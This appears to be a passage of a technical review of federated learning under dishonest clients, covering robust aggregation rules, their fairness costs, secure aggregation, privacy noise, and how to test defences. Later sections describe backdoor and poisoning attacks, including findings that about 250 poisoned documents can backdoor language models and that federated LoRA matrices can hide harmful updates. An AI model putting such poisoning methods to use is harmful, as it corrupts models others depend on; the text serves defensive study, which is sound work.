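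The guarantee covers a feature only if more honest clients have data on it than there are dishonest clients. With 17 honest clients and three dishonest ones, the dishonest share is 15%. If four honest clients have the feature, the limit on that share is 19% and the guarantee holds. If only two have it, the limit drops to 10.5% and the guarantee fails, however large the model is. This makes sense, since three dishonest clients could invent a feature and be just as convincing as two honest clients with a real one.

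More data per round may reduce the disagreement. In the 2026 analysis of federated regression, the part of the disagreement that grows with the model's remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/τ, where τ is the number of fresh examples each client uses per round. This helps clients whose samples differ by chance, but it can't help a client whose patients are unlike everybody else's.

### Which clients bear the cost

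Karimireddy and colleagues measured how much accuracy robust rules lose when there are no attackers. They divided handwritten digits by class among 20 honest clients and made each successive digit rarer. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, Krum 89.9%, the geometric median 82.6% and the coordinate-wise median 80.4%. The three robust rules had learned only the two or three most common digits. Centred clipping, which shortens distant updates but never discards them, matched plain averaging.

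The proposed remedy, bucketing, puts the clients into random groups, averages the updates in each group and applies the robust rule to the averages. With groups of two, accuracy rose to 93.3% for Krum, 97.3% for the geometric median and 95.6% for the coordinate-wise median. However, one dishonest client corrupts its whole group's average. If every dishonest client lands in a different pair, the share of corrupted averages is twice the share of dishonest clients, so a rule that withstands just under half of its inputs being corrupted can withstand only just under a quarter of the clients being dishonest.

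Real federations often have far fewer than 20 clients. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) tested robust rules on three medical datasets that divide naturally among four to six institutions. Some rules are unusable with so few clients. With four institutions, Krum can't protect against even one dishonest member, and a trimmed mean that drops one value from each end is the same as the median. Bucketing is impossible with four institutions, and with six it leaves only three groups.

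The table shows performance when everyone is honest but the server still guards against one attacker, with every institution counted equally. The heart disease figures are accuracy in per cent, the breast cancer figures measure how often the model ranks two patients' survival correctly, and the skin lesion figures are accuracy averaged over lesion types.

| Rule | Heart disease, 4 hospitals | Breast cancer, 6 regions | Skin lesions, 6 centres |
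|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 70.9 | 82.0 | 49.6 |
| Centred clipping | 73.4 | 81.9 | 49.4 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 72.8 | 79.2 | 44.3 |
| Geometric median | 70.1 | 79.7 | 44.2 |
| Krum | – | 69.0 | 23.2 |

Robust rules don't always do worse than the plain average, and two of them beat it on heart disease. But those two gave the smallest hospital, a Swiss one with 30 patients in the training data, only about half to two-thirds of an equal share of influence. On the skin data, the median gave the largest centre about half of an equal share. Malkani found that an institution's influence depended on how far its updates lay from the rest, whatever its size. Centred clipping has the best record here, as it had on the digits. The models were simple linear ones, so the figures could be different for full neural networks.

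Weighting hospitals by their number of patients can make things worse. The largest skin centre held 53.4% of the training images, so a weighted median returned that centre's update in every round. Accuracy at the second-largest centre fell to 43.1%, compared with 74.3% under a weighted average. The five smaller centres would have lost less than one percentage point by leaving the federation, so they had almost no reason to be in it. On heart disease, the weighted median gave the Swiss hospital no influence, and accuracy at the worst-served hospital fell from 63.0% to 58.8%. Malkani recommends choosing which updates to keep by counting institutions, and applying weights only afterwards.

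Excluding a client can weaken the model even when the client really is dishonest, because its honest data are lost too. No aggregation rule can make up for data that no other client has. With the median, the geometric median and centred clipping, removing either of the two largest heart hospitals lowered performance by 15 to 19 percentage points before any attack took place.

### The truncated-quadratic rule

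The rule that Wang and colleagues published in July 2026 responds to a weakness in centred clipping. A distant update still pulls the result towards it, even after the server has shortened it. In the seven-update example, where two liars send 10, one clipping step gave 1.14. If the server repeats the step, the result settles at 1.2, where the pull of the two liars balances that of the five honest clients. Wang and colleagues prove that when outliers pull in a common direction, this bias grows with both the heterogeneity and the dishonest share. It also builds up from round to round.

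Their rule scores each update by a truncated quadratic, which equals half the squared distance up to τ and stays constant beyond it. A constant has no slope, so a distant update doesn't pull at all. The server repeats

v_new = v + (1/n) Σ (x_i − v) × I_i

where I_i is 1 if update i lies within τ of v and 0 otherwise. Starting from the median of the seven updates, 1.1, with τ = 0.5, the server gets 1.03, then 1.01, and approaches the honest average of 1.0. The theory sets the cut-off by

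τ² = ((1 − δ)/δ) × (D² + V)

where D is the distance from v to the honest average and V is the variance of the honest updates. The more the honest clients differ, the further out the server looks.

In the tests on handwritten digits described earlier, Wang and colleagues sorted half the data by label before handing it out. They also tried more uneven data, with six of the 20 clients dishonest. With 70% of the data sorted, the new rule's lowest accuracy over the six attacks was 92.1%, while every other rule's was about 10%, no better than guessing. On small colour photographs, with 40% of the data sorted and four of the 25 clients dishonest, the new rule's lowest accuracy was 68.2% and the best alternative's was 53.3%.

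These gains are large, but the floor remains. The proven limit on the squared gradient includes the term 36κG², which is about 517G² when six of 20 clients are dishonest. The minimum for any method is 0.075G², so the theory leaves a nearly 7,000-fold gap. The rule also discounts honest outliers more than clipping does. Starting from the median, it would ignore the fifth hospital completely, as it did the ten contributors who sent 21 in the earlier example. Wang and colleagues report overall accuracy, which can stay high even when the rule ignores a few honest clients.

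### When the server can't see single updates

So far the server has been able to read every update. Many federated systems try to prevent this, because an update can reveal a lot about the data used to compute it. A common protection is secure aggregation, which shows the server only the sum of the updates.

In a simple version, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose clients A, B and C have updates of 1.0, 1.2 and 0.9. A and B share the number 7, A and C share 4, and B and C share 3. They send

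A: 1.0 + 7 + 4 = 12.0
B: 1.2 − 7 + 3 = −2.8
C: 0.9 − 4 − 3 = −6.1

The secret numbers cancel in the sum, which is 3.1, the same as 1.0 + 1.2 + 0.9. The protocol is designed so that the server can't work out any client's update from the three messages, but this also hides bad updates. If C wants to send −20, its message is −27, which looks no stranger than the others. The server can't take a median of the updates, measure distances between them or test one of them on trusted data. It can only take the plain average, which gives no protection.

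One compromise is to apply secure aggregation within small groups and a robust rule to the group sums, as in bucketing. The server then sees only the sums, not any individual client's update. Larger groups give more privacy but less robustness, because fewer dishonest clients are needed to corrupt a majority of the sums. With 20 clients in five groups of four, three dishonest clients in different groups are enough.

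The other way is to run the robust rule on hidden numbers. *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) does this with two servers. Each client splits its update into two random-looking parts that add up to the true value, such as 8.3 and −7.3 for an update of 1.0, and sends one part to each server. The servers can add and subtract hidden numbers separately, but they have to exchange messages to multiply or compare them. A median needs many comparisons, so researchers in this area prefer rules like Krum, which mostly need distances.

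Computing distances is also slow, because each one takes a multiplication for every parameter. FLAME, for example, filters updates by the angles between them. With 32 clients and a network of about 11 million parameters, one round of a version that keeps the updates hidden took the servers 14,840 seconds, or about four hours. At that rate, a thousand rounds would take 172 days. The servers also exchanged about 17 terabytes of data in that one round.

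The new framework, ABBR, shrinks the updates before comparing them. Both servers generate the same public table of random +1s and −1s and use it to combine the 11 million hidden numbers into 2,332. This takes only additions and subtractions, so the servers don't need to communicate. These random combinations roughly preserve distances. With the settings that Zhang and colleagues chose, the squared distance between any given pair of shortened updates has at least a 98.9% chance of being within 10% of the true value. The servers filter the short versions and then add up the full versions of the updates that passed.

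The same round of FLAME took 133 seconds and used 3.7 gigabytes, so a thousand rounds would take about a day and a half. For the four rules tested at this size, the preparatory phase was 84 to 161 times faster than before, and the main phase was 590 to 688 times faster.

Because the shortened distances are only approximate, a bad update may pass the filter. Among the updates that pass, ABBR therefore cuts any longer than the median down to the length of the shortest. This limits an attacker's influence, but an honest client with unusual data may also send long updates and would lose influence too. Zhang and colleagues report that ABBR resists attacks almost as well as the slower versions.

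ABBR requires that fewer than half of the clients be dishonest, and that both servers follow the protocol and never pool their information. The second requirement is mostly organisational. A suspicious client wouldn't trust two servers owned by the same company, so somebody has to find two operators that the clients believe won't collude.

### Noise added for privacy

Secure aggregation hides individual updates, but their sum and the finished model can still reveal something about a client's data. Differential privacy limits this leakage by adding random noise. With client-level differential privacy, replacing all of one client's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance for failure. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise.

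How much the noise distorts the average depends on who adds it. If the clients trust the server, the server adds noise once, to the total. If they don't, every client has to add enough noise to protect itself. Suppose noise with a variance of 1 is enough. With 100 clients, noise added once to the total leaves a variance of 1/10,000 in the average, while noise added by every client leaves 1/100, a hundred times as much.

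Noise also makes it easier for dishonest clients to distort the result, because a robust rule's error limit grows with the variance of the honest updates, summed over all the parameters. If each client adds noise with a variance of only 0.0001 to each parameter of a network with 431,080 parameters, that sum rises by 43. A dishonest client could then send a vector of length 6 that passes for ordinary noise.

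*Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) reduces both problems with a method called CAFCOR. As in secure aggregation, each pair of clients shares a secret seed. In each round, both use it to generate the same noise, which one adds to its message and the other subtracts. Each client also adds a little noise of its own. Unlike in secure aggregation, the shared noise is moderate, so a single message is too noisy to reveal much about the client's data but still carries enough information for the server to filter.

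The filter starts by giving every update a weight of 1. On each pass, it finds the direction in which the updates vary most, measures how far each update lies from the weighted average along that direction, and reduces the weights of more distant updates by more, with the furthest dropping to zero. It stops when the total weight falls below n − 2f, where f here is an upper limit on the number of dishonest clients, and returns the weighted average from the pass where the variance in the worst direction was smallest. Its error depends on the variance in the worst direction instead of the sum of the variances in all directions. Independent noise spreads over all directions, so it adds much less to the variance in the worst direction than to the sum.

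The noise that honest clients share with dishonest ones doesn't cancel in the honest average, so the error grows with f. Ignoring constants, and with d for the number of parameters, the part of the error due to privacy is proportional to

(f + 1)d / (n²ε²)

compared with d/(n²ε²) for a trusted server and d/(nε²) when every client protects itself alone. With 100 clients, five of them dishonest, these are in the ratio 6 to 1 to 100. The term of order κG² from differing data comes on top.

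In the main experiment, five of 100 clients were dishonest. CAFCOR reached 83% accuracy on handwritten digits and 72% on pictures of clothing, the same as training with a trusted server and no attackers. When the dishonest clients passed their seeds to the server, accuracy on digits fell by eight percentage points. When every client protected itself alone, accuracy barely rose above 30%.

This result is weaker than it looks because all the honest clients had similar data, so the comparison with a trusted server leaves out the hardest part of federated learning. The privacy parameter ε was also high, at 27.8 for the digits and 39.6 for the clothing. Since e^27.8 is about 1.2 trillion, the formal privacy guarantee is very weak, though the actual leakage may be far smaller. The method also assumes that the server follows the protocol, even if it tries to infer clients' private data. CAFCOR shows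 that privacy noise and filtering can work together reasonably well, but it probably doesn't yet show that they can do so with strong privacy and clients whose data differ widely.

### Clients that outsource their own training

A federated client may outsource its training, as when a heart-rate sensor leaves it to a gateway or a cloud service. The server's operator then depends on a third party they may not know about.

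Alkharsh and colleagues checked the 29 systems in their November 2026 survey for three kinds of evidence about such an update. Freshness means the update belongs to the current round and model. Prescribed work means the service ran the agreed training. Admission means the outcome of a check decides whether the server accepts the update. They credit only one system, WW-FL, with all three. Only two others, Zkfhed and VerifyVFL, fully support the claim that the service did the prescribed work. VerifyVFL checks the returned gradients but doesn't tie them to the current round, so a correct result from an earlier round might pass. The papers on many of the remaining systems don't report on these properties, but the systems may still have them.

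Several systems rely on authenticated messages, and Alkharsh and colleagues tested this protection. They split a small network between a workstation and a Raspberry Pi that stood in for the sensor. The workstation attached to each message a code computed from the message, a secret key, and details such as the round and the model's state. An attacker without the key altered messages, replayed old ones and moved them to the wrong context, and the Raspberry Pi rejected all 24 attempts.

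Then the workstation itself cheated. It did only part of the work, reused old results, reversed gradients or substituted other values, and computed a fresh code each time. The device accepted all 180 of these messages because the workstation had the key and its codes were valid. Reusing old results cut the workstation's computation by a median of 56%, so a paid service would have good reason to do it.

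Delegation also exposes data that federated learning was supposed to keep on the device. In the same test, the labels, which recorded what activity a person was doing, never left the device. A simple classifier could still identify the activity from the gradients passed between the two machines, with about 92% accuracy, against 8% for guessing. In a second test, the device encrypted its data, but the service received the model's errors unencrypted. The model started with all its parameters at zero, so its first prediction was zero and its first error was minus the true heart rate.

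The delegating client holds the data, so it can use methods that the federated server no longer can. It could hire two services and compare their results, ask for a proof, or have its owner's laptop replay a few steps. The obstacle is that the device is small. In the encrypted test, delegating raised the device's peak memory use from 7.6 megabytes with local training to about 88, and the data it sent from 0.009 megabytes to 16. None of the 29 systems has both figures reported for the delegating device, so it isn't clear that a real sensor could run even WW-FL. Even if a client verified its service perfectly, the server would still have to trust the client's data.

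## Testing a federated defence against an informed attacker

The proven limits on a robust rule's error can be thousands of times looser than the best possible ones, so a federation's operator must judge a defence mainly by experiments. Experiments can also mislead, because a defence's designers usually choose the attacks they test it on. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 papers on defences. About 40% of them relied on simple attacks, such as random noise or reversed gradients, and about 30% tested only on handwritten digits.

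Digits are so easy to learn that weak defences look good on them. When Khan and colleagues made 20% of clients dishonest, accuracy with the trimmed mean fell by only 1% or 2% on digits, but by up to 50% on small colour photographs.

### What a test has to fix

The result of an attack means little unless the test states six things.

1. The share of clients that the attacker controls.
2. What the attacker knows. It may know the aggregation rule, the honest clients' data, or even the updates they are about to send.
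3. Whether the attacker adapts its updates to the rule.
4. How much the clients' data differ.
5. How many clients the server draws in each round, and from how large a pool.
6. Two separate scores, one for lost accuracy and one for backdoor success.

A test should consider the share of clients an attacker controls together with how the server draws clients for each round. Many older backdoor tests put a fixed number of dishonest clients in every round, which an attacker can't arrange if the server draws at random. In an example from Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, the server draws 10 of 100 clients. An attacker would have to control about 70 of the 100 to get at least four places in 99% of rounds.

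A cautious test assumes that the attacker knows the defence's rule, because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once somebody leaks the code. It is a much stronger assumption that the attacker sees the honest updates before sending its own. Chen, Zhao and colleagues consider this unrealistic, because the attacker would have to wait for the slowest honest client and might miss the deadline. But an attacker can estimate the honest updates from the data on the clients it controls. It makes sense to test against attackers with and without access to the honest updates, treating those with access as the worst case.

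The test also needs four kinds of run, one for each combination of defence on or off and attack on or off. The run with the defence but no attack shows how much the defence harms ordinary training. The run with the attack but no defence, which uses plain averaging, shows whether the attack works. If it doesn't, the test can't show whether the defence helps.

Testers need to repeat each run because the outcome depends on which clients the server happens to draw. If a backdoor fails in all ten runs, its true chance of success could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). Success can also vary from round to round within a run, so the figure from the last round may be unusually high or low. Chen, Zhao and colleagues recommend reporting the average and the variation over the last tenth of the rounds.

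### Attacks fitted to the rule

Early defences were mostly tested against crude attacks. In 2019, Baruch and colleagues tested attackers that estimated the average and spread of the honest updates and sent values within that spread, which got past Krum and the trimmed mean. In 2020, Fang and colleagues tested attackers that knew the aggregation rule and fitted their updates to it. In 2021, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tested attackers that adapted to both the rule and the data in every round, looking for the most harmful update that the rule would still accept.

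Khan and colleagues tested the two later attacks against a trimmed mean, using pictures of clothing and 100 clients, 20 of them dishonest. With moderately uneven data, the attack of Fang and colleagues lowered accuracy from 88% to 80%. With very uneven data, the same attack lowered accuracy from 86% to 59%, and the 2021 attack lowered it to 51%. The attackers generally saw the honest gradients, so these figures are closer to a worst case than to what we should expect in practice.

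*SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Heyi Zhang, Yule Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest comparison. Its benchmark, FLPoison, tests 15 attacks against 17 defences in 2,040 settings. The table gives the model's accuracy in per cent, averaged over the defences.

| Attack | Handwritten digits | Small colour photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1 | 71.2 |
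| Random noise | 66.5 | 50.3 |
| Baruch and colleagues (2019) | 57.6 | 70.1 |
| Fang and colleagues (2020) | 60.9 | 50.5 |
| Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), one version | 60.3 | 65.7 |

Of the four attacks, the one from 2019 was among the most damaging on digits but nearly harmless on photographs, where plain noise did the most damage. An attacker that takes great care to look honest does less harm than it could. Withstanding one sophisticated attack is therefore poor evidence that a defence will withstand others, even simple ones.

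Averages also hide the effect of uneven data. On digits, the 2021 attack reduced accuracy from about 98% to about 89% when clients had similar data, and from about 93% to about 31% when they didn't.

Ideally, someone other than the defence's designer builds an attack specifically for it. Khan and colleagues did this for FLDetector, which predicts each client's next update from its earlier ones and removes clients whose updates stray too far from the prediction. Against standard attacks, FLDetector had found every dishonest client on images of digits and clothing, but none on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters divided by writer, where honest clients differ more. Under the attack made for it, FLDetector missed some dishonest clients in all but one of the combinations tested and often removed honest ones.

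### Why backdoors need their own score

Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced backdoor attacks on federated learning in a 2020 paper. Their attacker knew only its own data and the shared model. The attacker trained a backdoored model that still did its ordinary task and that anomaly detectors did not flag, then enlarged its update so that averaging moved the shared model most of the way to the backdoored one.

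In FLPoison, this attack produced the attacker's answer for an average of 58% of the targeted inputs on digits. It also lowered ordinary accuracy to 70%, which an operator would probably notice. The simpler BadNets method, which trains on examples with a trigger and a false label, succeeded 73% of the time and left accuracy at 94%, which made it much harder to detect.

The next table compares some defences on digits, again in per cent. The first column of figures gives the average accuracy under eight attacks meant to ruin the model. The other two columns cover seven targeted attacks, six of them backdoors.

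| Defence | Accuracy under disruptive attacks | Accuracy under targeted attacks | Success of targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 62.4 | 89.6 | 76.7 |
| Limiting the size of updates | 77.9 | 91.5 | 75.6 |
| Centred clipping | 66.8 | 88.6 | 74.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1 | 89.0 | 69.2 |
| Geometric median | 59.5 | 94.8 | 62.5 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 72.5 | 90.1 | 42.4 |
| Krum | 58.4 | 88.4 | 29.1 |
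| FLAME | 76.6 | 95.3 | 22.2 |
| FLTrust | 92.0 | 94.2 | 18.8 |

Limiting the size of updates helped a good deal against disruption but hardly at all against targeted attacks. The geometric median kept accuracy near 95% even though most targeted attacks succeeded, so it would have ranked among the best defences in a test that measured only accuracy.

FLTrust did best on both counts, but its server had trusted data from the same distribution as the clients' data. The performance of FLAME, the angle-based filter, depended heavily on how the data were divided among clients. When clients took several training steps per round, targeted attacks against FLAME succeeded 6% of the time if clients had similar data and 40% of the time if their data were uneven.

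These conditions are harsh because every client took part in every round. An attacker with a few phones among millions would have far fewer chances to attack.

### The dispute over realistic attackers

Researchers disagree about whether anyone should plan for such conditions. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argued that most of the literature assumes unrealistically powerful attackers. Google's phone keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of the clients would control 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues suggested that a realistic attacker could poison the data on at most 0.1% of devices, and could directly edit the updates from at most 0.01%, since that requires taking over the device, which is harder.

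At those shares, even plain averaging held up fairly well in their tests. On small colour photographs, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.1% with poisoned data, and from 86.6% to 82.9% with edited updates. With a limit on update size or a robust rule, accuracy mostly fell by less than one point, even when 1% of clients were dishonest. They concluded that simple defences that need little computation are enough for large deployed systems.

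The main reason is that the server draws clients at random. If three of 34,000 clients are dishonest and the server draws 50 per round, a dishonest client takes part in only about one round in 230. But the result for plain averaging is weaker than it looks, because Shejwalkar and colleagues recorded the model's best accuracy in any round. A model that trained well for 200 rounds and then collapsed would still get a good score. To get that accuracy in practice, the server would have to notice the collapse and go back to an earlier model.

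Later work by some of the same researchers supports the argument. Khan and colleagues trained a language model on posts from about 340,000 users of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, drawing 50 users per round. An attack that did serious damage when the attacker controlled 20% of clients had no effect on plain averaging when the share was below about 2%. Yet Parsa and colleagues and many others still test with up to 40% of clients dishonest. Such tests are useful for finding a rule's breaking point, but they are little help in estimating the risk to a phone keyboard.

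A tiny share of compromised members isn't realistic in every federation. In a federation of six hospitals, one compromised member is 17% of the total. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that such institutions have contracts and professionally maintained systems, which make a takeover unlikely. But a test should still show what happens if one occurs. For federations this small, the large compromised shares assumed in the literature are about right.

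The share of clients an attacker can afford also depends on the size of the federation. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the price of a cheap phone at about $25, so 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million, plus the work of running them. Adding 500 phones to a federation of 10,000 would give an attacker nearly 5% of the clients for $12,500. An operator should therefore estimate what an attacker might spend and calculate the share of clients that would buy.

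The argument's larger gap is that it covers only attacks on overall accuracy. Chen, Zhao and colleagues tested six backdoor attacks against plain averaging with no defence. Of the 100 clients, 1 to 10 were dishonest, and ten clients were drawn at random each round. They also varied the clients' data, computing power and connections. Attacks that had succeeded almost everywhere under idealised conditions became erratic, and giving the attacker more clients didn't always help. Some attacks mostly failed on shopping and hospital records, but several still succeeded most of the time on photographs, film reviews and news articles.

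The realists are probably right about attacks on accuracy in very large federations, where drawing contributors at random and limiting the size of their updates look like a sensible default. Nobody has shown that this also stops backdoors. Few operators have a stronger defence ready to use, since only three of the 14 federated-learning platforms that Chen, Zhao and colleagues list include a robust rule such as Krum.

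### When a few hundred documents are enough

A small share of poisoned data is less reassuring if a backdoor depends on the absolute number of poisoned examples. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. It found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on 6 to 260 billion tokens. If each document had 1,000 tokens, the poisoned documents would make up about one token in a million of the largest dataset.

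The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, and *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports something similar for fine-tuning both open-weight and closed-weight models. An attacker's share of the data can therefore shrink towards zero as the dataset grows without the attack becoming any harder.

This result applies only partly to federated learning, because Souly and colleagues trained on data held in one place. Suppose a million phones hold 100 messages each, and an attacker controls three of the phones (0.0003%) and poisons all 300 of their messages. If the server draws 1,000 phones in each of 1,000 rounds, the attacker's phones take part about three times in total, so training uses each poisoned message about once, as it might if all the data were held in one place.

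But the poison is now concentrated in three clients' updates, and the server can shorten or reject a whole update, whereas in central training the same messages would be scattered among millions of others. There is also a 5% chance that the server never draws any of the three phones. Averaging the results of many clients' local training also differs from training on all their data together, so the number of examples needed could be higher or lower.

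Other differences help the attacker. A dishonest client can edit its update directly instead of training normally on poisoned messages. The server also can't search private messages for suspicious text, as a company can with its own dataset. So the figure of 250 is not a safety threshold for a federation, but it is a good reason to distrust any argument that a backdoor must fail because the attacker's share is tiny.

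There is still little direct evidence on federated fine-tuning of language models. *FedGraph* (2026), a defence for this setting, describes the effect of backdoors there as underexplored. *BackDFL* (2026), a backdoor benchmark for federations with no central server, uses six image datasets and one of movement data from sensors, but no text.

In some federated versions of LoRA, clients send its two small added matrices separately, although only their product changes the model. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Comes with Low Security*, showed on several language models that each matrix can look harmless while the product does damage. Their attacker needed neither the training data nor help from other clients, and standard anomaly detectors missed the attack. A defence for LoRA should therefore examine the product, and a test should include an attacker who knows whether the defence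 does this.

### Warning signs during training

Even a well-tested defence can face an attack that nobody tested it against, so the operator should keep monitoring once training starts, though each of the usual warning signs misses some attacks.

| Warning sign | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out data falls | Backdoors, and small losses that look like the model's natural limit |
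| Accuracy swings between rounds | Attacks that work steadily |
| Accuracy falls for one class or one group of clients | Backdoors whose trigger isn't in the test data |
| A client sends a very large update | Harmful updates of ordinary size |
| Several clients send nearly identical updates | Colluders who vary their updates |
| A client departs from its own past behaviour | Clients that were dishonest from the start, or that take part too rarely to have a record |

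Small losses in accuracy are hard to detect because the operator doesn't know how good the model should be. Shejwalkar and colleagues describe an operator whose model could have reached 85% accuracy. If an attack holds it at 78% to 82%, the operator may assume the model can't do better. A trial run with a few trusted clients would give a rough baseline.

Swings in accuracy can reveal a crude backdoor. In tests by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, one attack on the shopping records reached a high success rate only where ordinary accuracy collapsed. Another attack, which targeted rare inputs in the hospital records, succeeded consistently with little loss of accuracy, so a defender watching for such swings would probably have missed it.

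Uneven data cause false alarms as well as misses. *FedSurrogate* (2026) notes that such data can make honest clients look like colluders or fail a test on trusted data. If secure aggregation hides individual updates, the operator cannot observe the last three signs in the table.

False alarms matter most when attackers are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 clients are dishonest, and a detector flags 90% of dishonest clients and 5% of honest ones. It will flag about nine dishonest clients and 500 honest ones, so fewer than 2% of those flagged are dishonest. Removing them all would discard the data of about 500 honest clients, quite possibly the most unusual data in the federation. It is better to investigate flagged clients or temporarily reduce their weight.

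When there is strong evidence that a client is dishonest, the operator has to remove the client and also undo its earlier updates, which are still part of the model. This means going back to a model saved before the client first took part and retraining from there without it. FedRecover tries to reduce the retraining work by estimating most of the honest clients' updates from stored records. In one comparison by Khan and colleagues, it reached about 76% accuracy, while starting again with only the honest clients reached about 80% for the same amount of communication. Both methods depend on the operator identifying the dishonest clients correctly.
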